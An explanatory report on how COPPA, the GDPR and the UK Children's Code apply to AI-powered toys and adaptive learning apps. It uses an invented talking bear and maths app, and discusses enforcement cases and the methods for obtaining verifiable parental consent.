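# Children's data protection in AI toys and learning apps under COPPA and the GDPR

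## How AI toys and learning apps use children's data, and which laws apply

AI toys use an AI model, usually over the internet, to hold open-ended conversations or adapt their behaviour. Adaptive learning apps choose what to show a child next based on what the child did before. Both send what children say and do to the company that sells the product, and often to other companies that supply parts of the service. In the United States, the main law on such data is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which protects children under 13. In the European Union, it is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers people of every age and has a few provisions specific to children. The UK has its own version, the UK GDPR.

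Talking toys predate current AI models. Mattel's Hello Barbie used speech recognition to choose among more than 8,000 prerecorded lines (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, *If My Toy Could Talk*, 2026). Newer toys such as Grem and Bondu run on large language models, which are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) reports that these toys share open-ended spoken dialogue, memory across conversations and personalised replies. These features require data. A manufacturer cannot predict what a child will tell a toy that accepts any subject, and the toy can refer to last week's conversation only if some record of it remains.

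### One sentence through the example bear

The example bear is an invented plush toy for children aged 4 to 8. It sends speech to an outside language model, keeps a memory of earlier conversations, and is sold in the US, the UK, Ireland and Germany. A six-year-old tells it, "Ella pushed me at school and my tummy hurts."

The microphone turns the sentence into a sound file, which for a few seconds only the toy holds. To send the file over the home's wifi, the toy adds a device serial number, the time and the household's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). The recording may contain more than the child's sentence. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), which tested Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, found that some toys listen constantly for a wake word and start up in response to background talk. *AI Toys Advisory* (2025), from the US campaign group Fairplay, adds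 that toys may record other children whose parents have not consented.

Speech recognition software on a server then converts the recording into text. Some makers hire another company for this. Mozilla's *Moxie Robot* (2023), a review of a robot for children aged 5 to 10, describes how the maker, Embodied, sent audio to Google's speech-to-text service and got a transcript back. The recording and the transcript can be kept for different lengths of time. The toy maker Curio says it keeps no raw audio but stores transcripts for 90 days, during which parents can view and delete them. Deleting the recording protects the child's voice but does little to protect the content of the bear's sentence, because Ella's name, the trouble at school and the stomach ache are all in the transcript.

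Next, the maker's software assembles a prompt, the text that the language model works from. It contains instructions about the bear's character, saved facts about the child, the last few turns of the conversation and the new sentence. ToyTalk, the classroom system that Xiao and colleagues built, similarly generates each reply from saved character settings and the conversation so far. The example bear sends the whole prompt to the model's provider every time, so a fact that the child mentioned in March may be sent again in June. The provider sends back a reply and may keep a log of the prompt and the reply. Other designs send less data. Moxie passed part of a transcript to OpenAI only when Embodied's own software had no answer, and Embodied filtered the reply before the robot spoke it. Mozilla also reports Embodied's assurance that neither Google nor OpenAI stored the information.

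A speech synthesiser, possibly from yet another company, turns the reply into sound. A reply such as "I'm sorry Ella pushed you" repeats what the child said, so it is also a record of the child's words. Makers do keep these audio replies. *Blumenthal and Blackburn Demand Answers From Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*, from Senator Blumenthal's office, includes a letter that describes stored audio replies from thousands of conversations with Miko toys.

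After the talk, the bear's software picks out what seems worth keeping and saves it to the child's profile on cloud servers the maker rents. The profile now records that the child has a classmate called Ella, has trouble at school and gets stomach aches, although the last entry generalises from a single remark. Embodied kept its interpretation of what a child's play meant for the child's development, which it called Insight Data. Miko's privacy policy mentions data on users' "emotional states". In a letter from Senator Blackburn's office, senators asked the company what that meant.

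The parent app shows the family some of this data. It also collects the parent's email address, payment details and a record of consent. Embodied used an outside firm, PRIVO, to check that the person consenting was a parent, so PRIVO held identity details that Embodied never received. Common Sense Media found that Grem and Bondu gave parents written transcripts but Miko 3 did not, and that some transcripts were missing words without explanation.

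Outsiders have trouble finding out which companies have handled something a child said. Another letter from Senator Blackburn's office asked a toy maker why its privacy policy no longer listed OpenAI and Perplexity among the companies that collect or maintain children's information. Anyone auditing such a product therefore needs its contracts and a record of its network traffic as well as its privacy policy.

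Data from a learning app passes through fewer steps than data from an AI toy. The example maths app in this report is a fictional product for ages 8 to 14 that both families and schools buy. When the app asks a ten-year-old for 3/4 + 1/8, the child types 4/12. The app sends the answer to the maker's server with the account number, the device identifier, the time taken and the hints used. The server marks the answer wrong and updates the learner model, which is the stored estimate of what the child knows and how the child learns.

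One common method for this, Bayesian knowledge tracing, treats a skill as either known or unknown and revises the probability after each answer. Suppose the app starts at 60% for adding fractions. It assumes that a child who has the skill still slips 10% of the time, and that a child without it guesses right 20% of the time. After a wrong answer the estimate becomes

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.16.

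The app then picks an easier exercise, and a parent or teacher sees fractions flagged as a weak spot. The maker holds the child's four-character answer, the timing and the 16% estimate, which the maker calculated itself. A school that bought the app can see all three.

### The two laws

Congress enacted COPPA in 1998 and left the detail to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, whose COPPA Rule took effect in April 2000. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2013) widened the definitions of "operator" and "personal information" and brought recordings of a child's voice under the Rule. The FTC began its next review in 2019, with voice-enabled connected devices among the subjects, and received more than 175,000 comments. It published the resulting amendments in April 2025 (FTC, 2025), and they took effect on 23 June 2025. Companies had until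 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the amendments, all of which now apply.

COPPA applies to operators, the businesses that run an online service and collect children's data or have others collect it for them. It covers operators whose services are directed to children under 13 and operators who actually know they are collecting data from a child under 13. An operator must notify parents and obtain verifiable parental consent before it collects, uses or discloses a child's personal information. Parents may review their child's data, have it deleted and stop further collection. The operator must keep the data secure and limit how long it is kept, and it may not require a child to provide more data than is reasonably necessary to take part in a game or activity.

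The GDPR has applied since May 2018, and the UK kept it in domestic law after leaving the EU, alongside the Data Protection Act 2018. Its duties fall mainly on the controller, the body that decides why and how to use personal data, and to a lesser degree on processors, which handle data on a controller's instructions. Almost anything a company does with personal data counts as processing, including storing and deleting it. Each purpose needs one of six lawful bases: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or the legitimate interests of the controller or another party, unless the person's own interests outweigh them.

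Besides having a lawful basis, the maker must follow the principles in Article 5 of the GDPR. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (Addae, Rogachova and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven: lawfulness, fairness and transparency; purpose limitation; data minimisation; accuracy; storage limitation; integrity and confidentiality; and accountability. They apply to every copy of the bear's sentence about Ella. Purpose limitation restricts the maker from using words collected for a conversation for an unrelated purpose. Accuracy matters for the profile entry about stomach aches. Common Sense Media found that the "insights" existing toys offer parents are unreliable and potentially misleading.

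Few of the GDPR's provisions mention children. Under Recital 38, children merit specific protection because they may be less aware of the risks and of their rights. Recitals guide interpretation but create no duties of their own. Article 12 requires clear notices, particularly when the reader is a child. Article 8 applies only where a company relies on consent for an online service that it offers directly to a child. A parent must then give or authorise consent if the child is under 16, or under a lower age, down to 13, that the member state has chosen. A company with another valid legal basis doesn't need this authorisation, but it must still follow the GDPR's other rules. Addae and colleagues therefore overstate Article 8 when they present it as a general condition for using younger children's data.

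In the UK the Children's Code fills in much of what the GDPR leaves general. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, wrote it under the Data Protection Act 2018 and has expected companies to conform since September 2021. It covers online services likely to be used by under-18s, whether or not the company had children in mind. Its 15 standards are:

- the best interests of the child
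- data protection impact assessments
- age-appropriate application
- transparency
- no detrimental use of data
- keeping to published policies and community standards
- high-privacy default settings
- data minimisation
- limits on data sharing
- geolocation off by default
- openness with the child about parental controls
- profiling off by default
- no nudging towards weaker privacy
- connected toys and devices
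- online tools for exercising rights

The Code covers the example bear through its standard on connected toys, meaning toys that send or receive data, with or without AI. The ICO and the courts must take the Code into account, and a company that ignores it will struggle to show that it complied with the UK GDPR, although departing from the Code is not an offence in itself. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since added a related duty to the UK GDPR. Providers of services that children are likely to use must consider how best to protect and support children when designing how those services handle data.

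COPPA and the GDPR differ mainly in how much a parent's consent permits. COPPA relies on notice and parental consent. Suppose the bear's maker wants the parent app to log the child's exact location all day. Under COPPA, clear notice and valid consent would meet most of the requirements, as long as the maker did not make tracking a condition of playing. Under the GDPR, the same consent would only supply a lawful basis. The maker would still have to show that it needed all-day tracking for a specific purpose, and consent would not make excessive collection lawful. The GDPR also allows some uses without consent. For example, the maker might rely on legitimate interests to keep a security log, but the GDPR's principles and the child's rights would still apply to that log.

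Consent-based protection also depends on parents having a real choice. Mozilla pointed out that parents could withdraw consent for the Moxie robot at any time, but the robot, which cost $800 on sale, would then stop working. COPPA generally lets an operator end the service when a parent withdraws consent. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, which makes such an arrangement much easier to challenge.

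The laws also cover different ages. Once a user of the example maths app turns 13, COPPA doesn't cover any new data the app collects from them, but the GDPR still applies for the rest of their life.

### What counts as personal data

COPPA lists the kinds of information it covers, and the current list is in the eCFR, the US government's online code of federal regulations. The GDPR instead defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person.

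| Data | COPPA | GDPR and UK GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of the child's voice | Covered, as an audio file containing a child's voice | Covered |
| Transcript | Covered once combined with a listed identifier, such as a device number | Covered if the child or anyone mentioned is identifiable |
| Serial number, IP address or cookie number | Covered if it can recognise a user over time and across services | Covered where it can single out a person, alone or with other data |
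| Location | Covered if precise enough to give a street and town | Covered at any precision if tied to an identifiable person |
| Inference, such as "weak at fractions" | Not covered if drawn from sources other than the child; less clear if drawn from the child's own words or answers | Covered |

COPPA regulates information collected from a child. If a father types his daughter's name and birthday into the parent app, those details fall outside the core of the law because they came from an adult. Under the GDPR, they are the daughter's personal data no matter who typed them. An adult's voice in the background of a recording also falls outside COPPA's core but is personal data under the GDPR.

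Inferences are the hardest category. A consumer group urged the FTC to treat whatever a company infers about a child as information "concerning the child", and industry groups asked it to confirm the opposite. The FTC left the wording unchanged, explaining that it cannot cover inferences drawn from information that came from sources other than a child. That reasoning does not exclude the bear's note about stomach aches or the maths app's 16%, since both derive from what a child said or typed, but the Rule does not expressly include them either. The operator needs consent to use the underlying words and answers anyway, so the cautious course is to describe the inferences in the notice and delete them along with the data they came from.

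European law is clearer on this point. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. A learner model resembles a running set of examiner's comments, so it is probably personal data too.

COPPA and the GDPR may still apply to a file after the child's name is removed. Embodied said it stored data from its Moxie robot anonymously, but Mozilla objected that such data can be easy to re-identify, depending on what the child has told the robot about their home and life. A transcript in which a child names a school, a classmate and a street identifies the child fairly well on its own.

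### When a voice becomes biometric data

A voiceprint is a set of numbers, calculated from voice recordings, that captures what is distinctive about one person's voice so that software can recognise it later. The example bear can turn speech into text without a voiceprint, but it would need one, or something similar, to tell two sisters apart and keep a separate memory for each.

Since the 2025 amendments, COPPA's list of personal information has included any biometric identifier that "can be used" to recognise a person by wholly or partly automated means, such as a voiceprint. Several companies wanted the wording to be "is used", which would have exempted voiceprints that an operator stored but never matched. The FTC refused because the statute's other identifiers count however an operator uses them, and because the narrower wording might encourage companies to stockpile sensitive data for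 later use and would be difficult to enforce. It did drop the phrase "data derived from voice data", which was in its 2024 proposal, because some derived data cannot identify anyone. Measurements of pitch or loudness used only to transcribe a sentence would normally fall outside the biometric category, although the recording itself is still covered as an audio file.

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of special categories of data unless an exception applies, and the realistic exception for a company like the bear's maker is explicit consent. Biometric data fall into these categories only when the controller processes them to identify a person uniquely. An ordinary recording used for transcription is therefore personal data but not special-category data, while a voiceprint that tells the sisters apart is both. If the maker calculates a voiceprint but never uses it to recognise anyone, COPPA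 still treats it as a biometric identifier. Article 9 probably does not apply in that case, though the maker would struggle to justify having the voiceprint under the minimisation principle.

Article 9 can also apply to what children say to the bear. Health data are a special category too, and in *Lindqvist* (2003), a case under the GDPR's predecessor, the Court of Justice held that a web page's mention of a colleague's injured foot was health data. A child's remark that "my tummy hurts" is similar. A toy that invites a child to talk about anything will eventually record mentions of illness, religion or a parent's medical treatment, so its maker has to plan for special-category data even if it never uses voiceprints.

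### Who enforces the laws, and the maximum penalties

The FTC enforces COPPA, and the Justice Department usually takes the cases that seek civil penalties to court. State attorneys general can also sue on behalf of their residents. The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*. That figure dates from January 2025 and still applies. In the memorandum *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026), the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had left no price data for October 2025.

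If a court counted each child as one violation, the theoretical maximum penalty for 10,000 children would exceed $530 million. Courts must weigh factors such as culpability and ability to pay, and the actual amounts are usually set in settlements. In August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced a $400 million settlement with TikTok and its owner ByteDance, with $300 million due immediately and the rest due when a court order is entered. A month later a federal judge refused to approve a settlement that would have vacated an earlier consent decree between TikTok and the FTC, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026).

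National authorities enforce the GDPR. For the example bear, these would include Ireland's Data Protection Commission and the data protection authority of a German state, with the ICO responsible in the UK. Article 83 caps fines at €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of the principles, the rules on lawful bases and special categories, or people's rights. The cap is €10 million or 2% for breaches of Article 8 or the rules on security and impact assessments. The UK equivalents are £17.5 million or 4%, and £8.7 million or 2%. In each case the higher figure applies, so a start-up with €5 million in sales faces the same €20 million cap as one with €500 million, although regulators must keep each fine proportionate.

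COPPA gives families no right to sue. If a company misuses a child's recordings, a parent can complain to the FTC or a state attorney general, or look for a claim under state law. Under Article 82 of the GDPR and its UK counterpart, the parent can sue on the child's behalf for compensation for the harm, including distress.

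## Deciding whether a product is covered and who is responsible

Before a company writes a privacy notice or asks a parent for consent, it has to know whether COPPA or the GDPR applies to its product, and which of the companies behind the product must comply. Whether COPPA applies depends mostly on the product's audience. The audience hardly affects whether the GDPR applies, but it is difficult to decide which company is responsible for what under that law.

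### Whether COPPA applies

A company can work through COPPA's test in this order:

1. Does the product include a commercial online service that collects personal information?
2. Is that service, or part of it, directed to children under 13?
3. If so, are children its primary audience? If they are not, it is a mixed audience service and may screen users by age.
4. If the service is not directed to children, does the operator actually know that it is collecting personal information from a child under 13?

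The FTC reads "online service" broadly enough to include apps and connected toys. The example bear qualifies because it sends speech to a server. COPPA does not cover a plush toy that plays phrases from a chip, and it would not cover a toy that ran a small language model on its own processor and transmitted nothing. The toy with the language model would become covered if an update or a companion app began sending the child's words to the maker.

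To decide whether a service is directed to children, the FTC looks at:

- its subject matter, visual content and language
- animated characters, and activities or incentives that appeal to children
- music and other audio
- the age of any models, and the presence of child celebrities or celebrities popular with children
- advertising aimed at children, whether it promotes the service or appears on it

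The FTC also considers reliable data on who uses the service and evidence of its intended audience. The 2025 amendments added examples of such evidence: marketing materials and plans, what the company told consumers or other businesses, reviews, and the ages of users on similar services. These examples make an age disclaimer less useful. A maker whose terms set a minimum age of 13 will struggle to rely on that limit if it describes the toy to retailers as being for seven-year-olds.

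No single feature determines whether a service is child-directed, and the Rule sets no threshold for the share of young users. The FTC agreed with one industry commenter that a general audience service does not become child-directed merely because its content suits children. If only part of a service is child-directed, the duties apply to that part. For example, a general maths website with a section for primary school pupils would have to treat visitors to that section as children.

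To classify a service as mixed audience, the operator must first find that it is child-directed under the same factors, and then that children are not its main target. The operator may limit COPPA's protections to users who identify themselves as under 13. Until it learns a visitor's age by a neutral method, it may collect personal information only under the Rule's limited exceptions to parental consent.

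Children are plainly the bear's primary audience, since it is a plush toy with a character's voice and the box gives the ages as 4 to 8. The maths app is harder to classify because its age range of 8 to 14 straddles COPPA's limit. Five of those seven ages are under 13, and the maker designed the exercises and artwork for them too, so the safer reading is that children are the primary audience. COPPA does not protect a 14-year-old, but a service aimed primarily at children may not use an age screen to separate out older users, so the maker should give every user the same protections. The maker of an app for ages 12 to 16 would have a much stronger case for calling it a mixed audience service.

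### What counts as actual knowledge

The Rule does not define actual knowledge. In its statement accompanying the original 1999 Rule, the FTC said that an operator has such knowledge if, for example, it learns a child's age or grade from a registration form or from a worried parent. The FTC added that operators of general audience sites need not investigate their visitors' ages, but that it would look closely at sites that avoid asking for an age and instead ask what kind of school the visitor attends.

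This standard is easier to apply to forms than to conversations. Suppose a user mentions being in second grade to a general-purpose voice assistant. If an employee reads the transcript, the company knows the user is a child. If only software processes the sentence, it is less clear whether the company knows, although it would have trouble denying knowledge if its system had saved "user is seven" to a profile. The makers of the bear and the maths app cannot argue that they didn't know a user's age, because the operator of a child-directed service must comply either way.

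### Whether the GDPR applies

Article 3 of the GDPR covers companies with an establishment in the EU, such as a branch office, for data they use in the course of that establishment's activities. It also covers companies elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The UK GDPR has matching rules for the UK. Prices in euros, delivery to Germany and a German-speaking bear are good evidence of an offer to people in the EU, but a website that can be opened in Dublin is not enough by itself. The bear's maker is therefore subject to both laws even if all its staff and servers are in the United States, and it will usually have to appoint one representative in the EU and another in the UK. If a Texas company sells the maths app only to American families, one of them taking a tablet on holiday to Ireland does not normally bring the company under the GDPR.

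The GDPR exempts processing by a natural person for purely personal or household activities, such as a mother reading her son's conversations in the parent app. The exemption does not cover the company that supplies the app, even though, as makers sometimes point out, parents buy the toy and children use it at home. Recital 18 confirms that the GDPR applies to businesses that provide the means for household processing. Families can fall outside the exemption too, since the Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* that it did not cover publishing information on the open internet.

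### Dividing responsibility among the companies

A company's role under the GDPR depends on what it does with the data, regardless of how its contracts describe that role. Two companies that jointly decide why and how to use data are joint controllers. Article 26 requires them to agree on who handles which duties, but a parent may exercise the child's rights against either one.

For the example bear, the roles would normally be:

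| Company | COPPA | GDPR and UK GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Toy brand that sells the bear and decides what it remembers | Operator | Controller |
| Factory that builds the bear | No role, unless it also receives users' data | No role, unless it also handles users' data |
| App developer | Service provider if it runs the app for the brand; operator if the app is its own service | Processor if it handles data for the brand; no role if it only delivers code |
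| Analytics supplier | Service provider if it only measures how the app works; third party if it uses the data for its own ends | Processor, or a controller for its own uses |
| Language-model provider | Service provider if it only returns replies; third party if it trains its own models on the data | Processor for the replies, and a controller for its own uses |

The last two rows matter most because changing one setting can change a supplier's role. If the model provider uses the bear's conversations to improve its own products, it becomes a controller for that use under the GDPR, and the brand needs a lawful basis for sharing them. Under COPPA, the brand must also get parental consent to share them.

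A business that embeds another company's code can become a joint controller even if it never sees the data. In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online clothes shop placed Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it. The Court of Justice held the shop jointly responsible for collecting and transmitting the data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. An analytics kit in the bear's parent app could put the toy brand in the same position.

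Suppliers can also have their own duties under COPPA. A supplier's own service counts as child-directed once the supplier actually knows that the personal information it collects comes directly from people using a child-directed service. When the FTC adopted this provision in 2013, it said a supplier would probably have this knowledge if the child-directed service told it so, or if one of the supplier's representatives recognised the service as being for children. For AI toys, whether collection is direct depends on the route the data takes. The model provider is collecting from the child if the bear streams microphone audio straight to it, but receives the data from the brand if the bear sends speech to the brand's server, which then passes a prompt to the provider.

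Some model providers forbid customers to send them children's personal data or to build products for minors. Such a clause does not exempt a toy from either law. A brand that uses the model in a toy anyway is still the operator under COPPA and the controller under the GDPR, and it is also in breach of contract with a supplier that can cut off the service. Article 28 of the GDPR allows a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and COPPA requires an operator to obtain written assurances that recipients will protect children's data. A provider that refuses to accept such data is very unlikely to have given either.

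The clause lets the provider argue that it did not know children were using its model. That argument is weaker if its sales staff helped a plush-toy company set up the account. An auditor should therefore look for the provider's written agreement to this particular use, rather than accept its standard terms as a substitute.

### The Apitor case

The Department of Justice sued Apitor, a toy maker in Shenzhen, over another company's code. Apitor sells programmable robots for ages 6 to 14 on Amazon, and children control them through a free companion app. The department's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that Android users could not connect the app to the robot unless they gave the app permission to use the phone's location.

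Apitor may have had an innocent reason to request location permission, since before Android 12 an app generally needed it just to search for nearby Bluetooth devices. But when a user grants a permission to an app, third-party code in the app can use it too. Apitor's app included JPush, a software development kit (a package of ready-made code) from the Chinese company Jiguang. According to the complaint, once a user granted location permission, the app began collecting precise locations in the background and sending them to JPush's servers. Jiguang's privacy policy allowed it to use such data for advertising and share them with others.

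Apitor let users register or play as guests without asking for a parent's consent. In its privacy policy, the company said it was committed to complying with COPPA but did not mention that a third party was collecting location data. To win civil penalties, the government had to show that Apitor knew the law prohibited its conduct, or that the circumstances implied it knew. The government cited the stated commitment to COPPA in its complaint as evidence of this knowledge.

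Apitor settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The Department of Justice's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), filed on 29 September, sets a penalty of $500,000 but suspends it because Apitor could not pay. The full amount becomes due if the company misstated its finances. Apitor had 60 days to delete the personal information of its Android users unless it had notified parents and obtained their consent. It must also seek consent in future, submit a sworn compliance report after a year and create compliance records for ten years.

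The parties settled, so no judge ruled on a contested point, but the case is good evidence of how the FTC applies the Rule to embedded code. An operator is responsible for data that its service provider collects and for data that it benefits from letting someone else collect from its users. The complaint treats Apitor as the operator even though it traces the locations only to JPush's servers. The FTC said the duty to notify parents and get their consent applies "even if the data is collected by a third party". Under *Fashion ID*, a European court would probably reach a similar result. A developer should therefore list every kit in its app, check what each one transmits and which permissions it can use, and repeat the check after updates. Violations can add up quickly, because the Department of Justice counted each collection of a child's data as a separate violation.

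The US government applied COPPA to Apitor even though the company is in China. It relied on Apitor's sales to American consumers in its complaint, and it filed in northern California, where Google has its headquarters, because users downloaded the app from Google's store. Collecting money from a foreign seller is harder than suing one. In a statement attached to the Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2025), the FTC argued that the penalty and the injunction would deter other companies. An unpaid penalty would probably do little to deter a small overseas maker, so a US retailer has good reason to test such a toy's app before stocking it.

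### The UK's rules for connected toys

Under the Children's Code's standard on connected toys, a brand that supplies both the toy and its online functions is solely responsible for them. If the brand buys the online functions from another company, that supplier also has duties, which depend on whether it acts as a processor or a controller. The brand still cannot outsource its own duties.

The standard also affects the physical design. The bear's brand should expect siblings and friends of different ages to use the same toy. It should explain how the bear uses data before anyone buys it and again during set-up, because a plush toy has no screen to show a notice later. It should avoid collecting data when nobody realises the bear is listening. A light could show when the microphone is active, and a switch could turn off the connection so that the child can still play with the bear as an ordinary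 toy.

In June 2026 the ICO published final guidance on smart devices after a 12-week consultation. The guidance covers the whole smart device market, which includes toys, according to the law firm Trethowans' *New guidance published by the ICO* (2026). The ICO's *Guidance for consumer Internet of Things products and services* (2026) has separate sections on controllers and processors and on products that children are likely to use. The ICO's *Setting out our expectations for the smart device industry* (2026) addresses manufacturers and developers, and highlights informed consent, clear privacy information and tools for exercising data rights.

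Different companies would do this work for the bear. The brand has to decide what data the bear needs and write the privacy information. The factory has to build the light and the switch to the brand's specification, even if it never handles the data and so has no role under the UK GDPR. The app developer has to give parents a way to see and delete conversations. That tool will be incomplete unless the analytics supplier and the model provider can also find and delete their copies. As processors, they must help the brand respond to such requests. If the brand leaves this help out of its supply contracts, it may be unable to carry out a deletion it has promised.

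### Bills to extend COPPA to teenagers

Congress has been considering changes to both the age limit and the knowledge standard. The main proposal is the Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA 2.0). The Senate passed a version by unanimous consent on 5 March 2026, as its sponsor Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced. It would extend COPPA's restrictions to ages 13 to 16 but let those teenagers consent for themselves, according to The Washington Times (2026).

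The House passed its own version on 29 June, by 267 votes to 117, as part of the larger Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *June 2026 Redline Comparison of the Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection* (2026) describes the House text as raising the age limit for "children" to under 14 and creating a category of teens aged 14 to 17. The text would also cover any operator that "knows or should have known" a user's age group. The law firm Pillsbury says the House provisions would also restrict advertising targeted at individual minors and create new rights to correct and delete data.

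The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that courts would probably read "should have known" as constructive knowledge, meaning a company is treated as knowing what a reasonably diligent one would have found out. This would change little for the bear's brand, but the bear's model provider would find it harder to claim ignorance if the prompts it received described a talking bear for small children. The maker of the maths app would have to treat its 13-year-old users as children and its 14-year-old users as teens.

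Supporters want protection to continue after a child turns 13. Representative Tim Walberg's *House Passes Walberg and Lee's Legislation to Protect Children's Online Privacy* (2026) claims that over 90 percent of parents favour extending the rules to teenagers. A better argument is that a 13-year-old's record in the maths app is as revealing as a 12-year-old's. The current knowledge standard also gives general audience services a reason not to find out how old their users are.

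Opponents reply that a company can avoid liability under the new standard only by finding out every user's age. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, predicted that services would turn to driver's licences, passports and face scans, as Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports. This objection is serious for general services, because a privacy law could lead them to collect more sensitive data from both adults and children. It is much weaker for an AI toy, whose maker already knows who it is for. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, argues that the wider KIDS Act would give officials too much power over the design of online services.

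Several senators think the House package is too weak. Its version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill about harmful design, would require platforms to maintain "reasonable policies" against certain harms. The Senate's rival version would impose a duty of reasonable care in designing features. A Senate committee unanimously approved that version on 5 August 2026 (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that it was one of four bills the committee advanced that day, whose subjects included AI chatbots.

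As of August 2026, the House and Senate had not agreed on a common text for COPPA 2.0 or KOSA, and COPPA still covered only children under 13. Bills that have not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

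## Informing parents and obtaining valid consent

Under COPPA, operators must notify parents and obtain their consent before nearly all collection of a child's data, whereas the GDPR and the UK GDPR require a parent's consent only for some uses.

### The order of events under COPPA

Suppose a father in Ohio buys the example bear for his daughter. To comply with COPPA, the maker could arrange the set-up like this:

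1. The father installs the parent app and enters his email address. The bear's microphone stays off.
2. The app shows him a direct notice, which is a notice addressed to the parent, with a link to a fuller online notice.
3. He consents by a method that gives reasonable assurance that he is the girl's parent.
4. The maker turns on the microphone, and the bear sends its first recording.

If a child starts the sign-up, as may happen with the maths app, the maker first has to contact a parent. The FTC's Rule lets the maker collect the parent's or child's name and online contact details for that purpose only. If the parent does not consent within a reasonable time, the maker must delete these details.

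The direct notice must list the information the maker intends to collect from the child and explain how the maker will use it. It must identify any third parties that will receive the information, by name or specific category, and say why. It must also explain how to consent and state that the maker will collect nothing from the child if the parent refuses. The Rule bans unrelated or confusing material, such as an advert for another toy.

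The maker must link to the online notice from the app's home screen and from each place where it collects children's information. This notice names every operator involved, sets out the maker's retention policy and explains how parents can review or delete data. In 2025 the FTC decided that the notice must give both the names and the categories of third parties. The direct notice can stay short because the FTC allows it to link to the relevant part of the online notice.

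A material change in how a toy or app handles children's data requires a new notice and new parental consent. If an update adds a memory feature to a toy after a parent has consented, the maker has to notify the parent and ask for consent again.

When someone asks to review or delete a child's data or to stop further collection, the operator must check that this person is the child's parent, without making the process unduly burdensome. Without this check, a stranger could obtain a child's transcripts from a toy that stores conversations. The Rule protects an operator from liability if it follows reasonable procedures in good faith and still gives the data to the wrong person.

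### The Microsoft Xbox case

In 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay $20 million over a sign-up process that involved parents too late. To use Xbox Live, the company's online gaming network, people had to enter their name, email address and date of birth. According to the FTC, after users indicated they were under 13, Microsoft asked them for more information before it asked for a parent. Until late 2021 it asked these children for a phone number and had them accept its service agreement, which until 2019 included a pre-ticked box that let Microsoft send promotional messages and share user data with advertisers.

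The government also objected to Microsoft's direct notice to parents, which did not mention profile pictures or the Xbox user ID, a number that Microsoft combined with other information about the child. The notice referred parents to the company's general privacy statement for details, but the FTC said Microsoft should have described its practices in the notice itself. WilmerHale's *FTC Announces Enforcement Action Against Microsoft Over COPPA Violations* (2023) points out that the FTC faulted Microsoft for not telling parents about children's activity feeds, even though by default children could share them only with friends a parent had added.

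From 2015 to 2020, Microsoft kept data from sign-ups that parents never finished, sometimes for years. In a statement on Xbox Wire (2023), the company blamed a "data retention glitch". Fortune (2023) reports that Microsoft's own policy was to keep such data for no more than 14 days. The court order requires Microsoft to delete the data within two weeks of collecting it if no parent consents. The order binds only Microsoft, but two weeks is a sensible limit for other companies deciding what counts as a "reasonable time" under the Rule.

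Microsoft also had to seek consent for accounts created before May 2021 whose holders were still children, and to tell game publishers when the data it sent them was a child's. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2023), but the Justice Department's *Microsoft Agrees to Pay $20 Million Civil Penalty for Alleged Violations* quotes the local US attorney commending Microsoft for "quickly acknowledging" the illegal collection.

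Microsoft's remedy, according to its explanation quoted in The FPS Review's *FTC*, was to ask for a date of birth first and obtain a parent's consent before requesting a phone number or email address. The maths app could do the same by asking for an age, then a parent's email address, and requesting the child's name and school year only after the parent has agreed.

### The approved consent methods

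The Rule lists nine methods that satisfy its standard. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of Play* (2021) describes what parents must do under several of them. How someone could get around a method depends on what it checks.

| Method | What it shows | Effort and data from the parent | How a child could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed form returned by post, fax or scan | Someone signed as the parent | Printing and returning a form; name and signature | Forge the signature |
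| Credit card, debit card or online payment account that notifies the holder of each transaction | The person can use a payment account | A minute or two; card details | Borrow a card, or use the child's own debit card |
| Call to a free number with trained staff | The caller convinced staff | A phone call; voice and name | Ask an older sibling to call |
| Video call with trained staff | Staff saw someone who looked like an adult | A video call; face and perhaps the home | Ask another adult to appear |
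| Government ID checked against a database | The details match a real person | Typing in an ID number, such as a driver's licence number | Copy the number from a parent's wallet |
| Questions based on personal records | The person knows facts about an adult's past | Several multiple-choice questions; a search of the parent's records | Guess, or search through family papers |
| Photo ID matched to a live picture of the face | The person matches a genuine ID | Two photos and a face scan | Persuade an adult to pose without explaining why |
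| Email plus a confirming step | Someone controls an email account | Two short messages; email address | Give an email address that the child controls |
| Text message plus a confirming step | Someone controls a phone number | Two short messages; phone number | Answer on the child's own phone or a parent's unlocked one |

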